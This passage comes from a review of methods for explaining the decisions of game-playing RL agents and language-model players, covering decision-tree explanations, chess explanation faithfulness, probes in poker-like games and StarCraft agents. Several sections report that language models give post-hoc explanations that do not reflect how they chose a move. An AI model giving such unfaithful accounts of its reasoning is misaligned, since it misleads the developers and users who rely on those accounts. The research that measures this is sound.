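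Even if they had, the result might not apply to RL, because the reason an agent bought Banelings depends on what that agent computed, whereas a clash between dinner and a match is a fact about the schedule.

### Sensible reasons that may belong to another agent

A language model that can't see an agent's computation has to guess the agent's reasons from its behaviour. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to make this guess more reliable. The method trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, finds the branch that applies to the current position, and has a language model turn that branch into an explanation. An earlier version, in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), also let users ask clarifying and what-if questions.

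The main tests used a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew the real reasons for their actions. Some agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. The hard cases were positions where both kinds of agent would make the same move.

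In those positions, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agents were rescuing people. When they were exploring instead, it failed to identify their strategy in all 20 cases, even with a record of their recent moves. With the branch from the decision tree, it identified the strategy in 18 cases, but the agent's specific goal in only seven. Newer models may guess better, but they face the same problem as the commentators who tried to explain AlphaStar's moves.

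The researchers then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the tree-based explanations as with none, and about 14 times as high as with explanations based on recorded moves. This suggests that people predicted less accurately with the explanations based on recorded moves than with no explanation. They did about as well with the tree-based explanations as with ones written by a human expert.

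Participants also marked anything in the explanations that seemed false or illogical. Their marks were not significantly related to the statements the language model had actually invented, and the researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors. However, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.3 to 10, which is too wide to rule out some ability to detect them. More worryingly, some participants said in interviews that they noticed an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the better one, because it could have been true of a different agent.

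Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not represent the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to predict a teammate's next move, but a developer looking for a wrong prediction inside the agent needs an explanation that does more than match the agent's behaviour.

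### Giving the language model less to do

One way to prevent invented reasons is to not let a language model write the answer. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to turn a user's question, such as when the agent takes a certain action, into a database query. The query finds those moments in recorded play, another program groups similar ones, and a fixed template lists the conditions they share, such as one measurement being low and another high.

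The researchers tried three language models for the final wording, but all of them left out some of the information and presented some of it badly. These were fairly small models, and the leading ones of late 2026 would probably do better. But the template also has the advantage that its conditions are precise enough for a program to turn into rules and test against the agent's recorded choices. Its prose is stiff, and it describes patterns in the agent's behaviour rather than the agent's reasons.

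In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested how well language models could explain decisions without such help. They asked the models questions about seven environments small enough for a program to calculate every answer exactly. The questions included which action was best and whether a group of positions contained one from which the goal was unreachable. On cases selected for difficulty, Qwen3.5 scored 85%, Gemma 4 31B scored 70% and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 43%, below the 51% for random answers.

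Some results are far below the averages. In a scheduling task with uncertain job times, Qwen3.5 named a best action in only 25% of the test cases. A model that relies on its own understanding of such a task to explain a move would often start from a false claim. Gross and Spieker therefore treat passing these tests as a minimum requirement. This requirement matters less if a program supplies the facts and the language model only puts them into words. The tests also don't measure whether a model can identify a particular agent's reasons, because all the questions concern the best possible play.

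### When a language model is the player

If a language model plays the game itself, users can ask it directly why it made a move. But its answer is newly generated text, which may not describe the process that produced the move.

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, used 200 chess endgame puzzles to test whether language models' explanations reflect their decisions. The models chose a move and explained it. Parfenova then removed every direct mention of the move and gave the board and the remaining text to another model, which had to work out the move. If the explanation contained the real considerations behind the move, it should have made the move easier to identify.

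On a subset of 50 puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B identified the original move 4.7% of the time from the board alone and 7.3% with the masked explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It succeeded 68% of the time when the explanation named the move. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern. Most of the useful information in the explanation was therefore the name of the move, which the user already knows.

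This test is demanding and in some ways unfair. The guessing models were poor at the task and often failed to give a usable move, so a strong human player might have learned more from the same text. A correct explanation can also fit several moves. Even a high score would not have proved that the stated reason caused the move, because a model could choose a move and then invent a reason that points clearly to it.

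However, a written explanation can influence a model's choice of move even when it is unrelated to the position. When Parfenova gave another model a short explanation from a different puzzle, the correct move was among its top three in 26% of cases, down from 42% with no explanation.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared language models' answers with the information in the models' internal activity. The models played games with hidden information, including a form of poker. The researchers trained a simple formula, called a *probe*, to predict facts such as an opponent's card from the numbers inside the network. In four of five comparisons, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answers about the same facts.

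A probe shows that the network contains some information, but not that the model used it to choose a move. The researchers found that the models used it badly, since playing the best response to the probe's estimates would have improved the result in about 95% of games. A model could therefore describe its opponent's hand quite accurately without that description explaining its bet.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) instead judges a model's account of itself by whether it helps others predict what the model will do. For example, if a Tug of War player claims to buy Marines whenever Immortals attack, the claim can be tested in new positions where Immortals attack. Developers can therefore measure how well a model's stated reasons predict its behaviour and train it to improve. However, a rule can predict behaviour perfectly without describing how the model made its decisions.

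### What StarCraft players built on language models offer

*Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) describes TextStarCraft II as the first environment for testing language models in StarCraft II. Most of the models tested there beat the built-in opponent at level 5 of 10. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) presents EpicStar, a player with a memory, which faced built-in opponents mainly at levels 5 and 6. *JEV-Star* (2026) reports wins against level 7, the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat.

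In other systems, people use language to give orders. In *TacticCraft* (2025), a language model labels replays by tactical style so that people can ask a trained agent for a particular style of play. *Adaptive Command* (2025) lets players direct an agent during a game. Novice and intermediate players rated it highly for following instructions, but experts gave it lower scores. A player who has just ordered an attack knows one reason it happened, but not why the agent sent those particular units.

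The main results for these systems concern winning, speed or control, so explanation is mostly a by-product. *JEV-Star* perhaps has the most promising material for explanations. GPT-6 provides a lasting strategy, and a faster model called JEV picks the actions, with a median response time of 0.422 seconds. A user who could read the strategy would learn what the agent was trying to do, but might not learn why JEV chose one action over another.

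Some evidence suggests that the strategy affects play. Across 35 battle maps, the system eliminated an average of 37.69% of enemy forces, compared with 16.50% for an earlier version that used JEV alone. This comparison is better evidence than a reason written after the move, although the two versions may have differed in other ways. Changing one part of the strategy and checking whether the matching actions change would be a more direct test.

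### Reading the records of long-running agents

Language-model agents that write software or run experiments can work for hours and leave long records of messages, commands and files. Their users have too much to read, like someone given 131 predictions per purchase. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits such a record into an activity feed, a timeline, a list of files and a view of the commands.

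Eight people answered questions about two records each, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard with the same categories of information. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, or 38% less time (p = .023). They got 93% of answers right with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one participant's score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of that gap.

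The questions were about facts such as how long a step took or which files the agent had produced, and the quiz included hints about where to look. Participants saved the most time on questions about those files, at 74 seconds per question.
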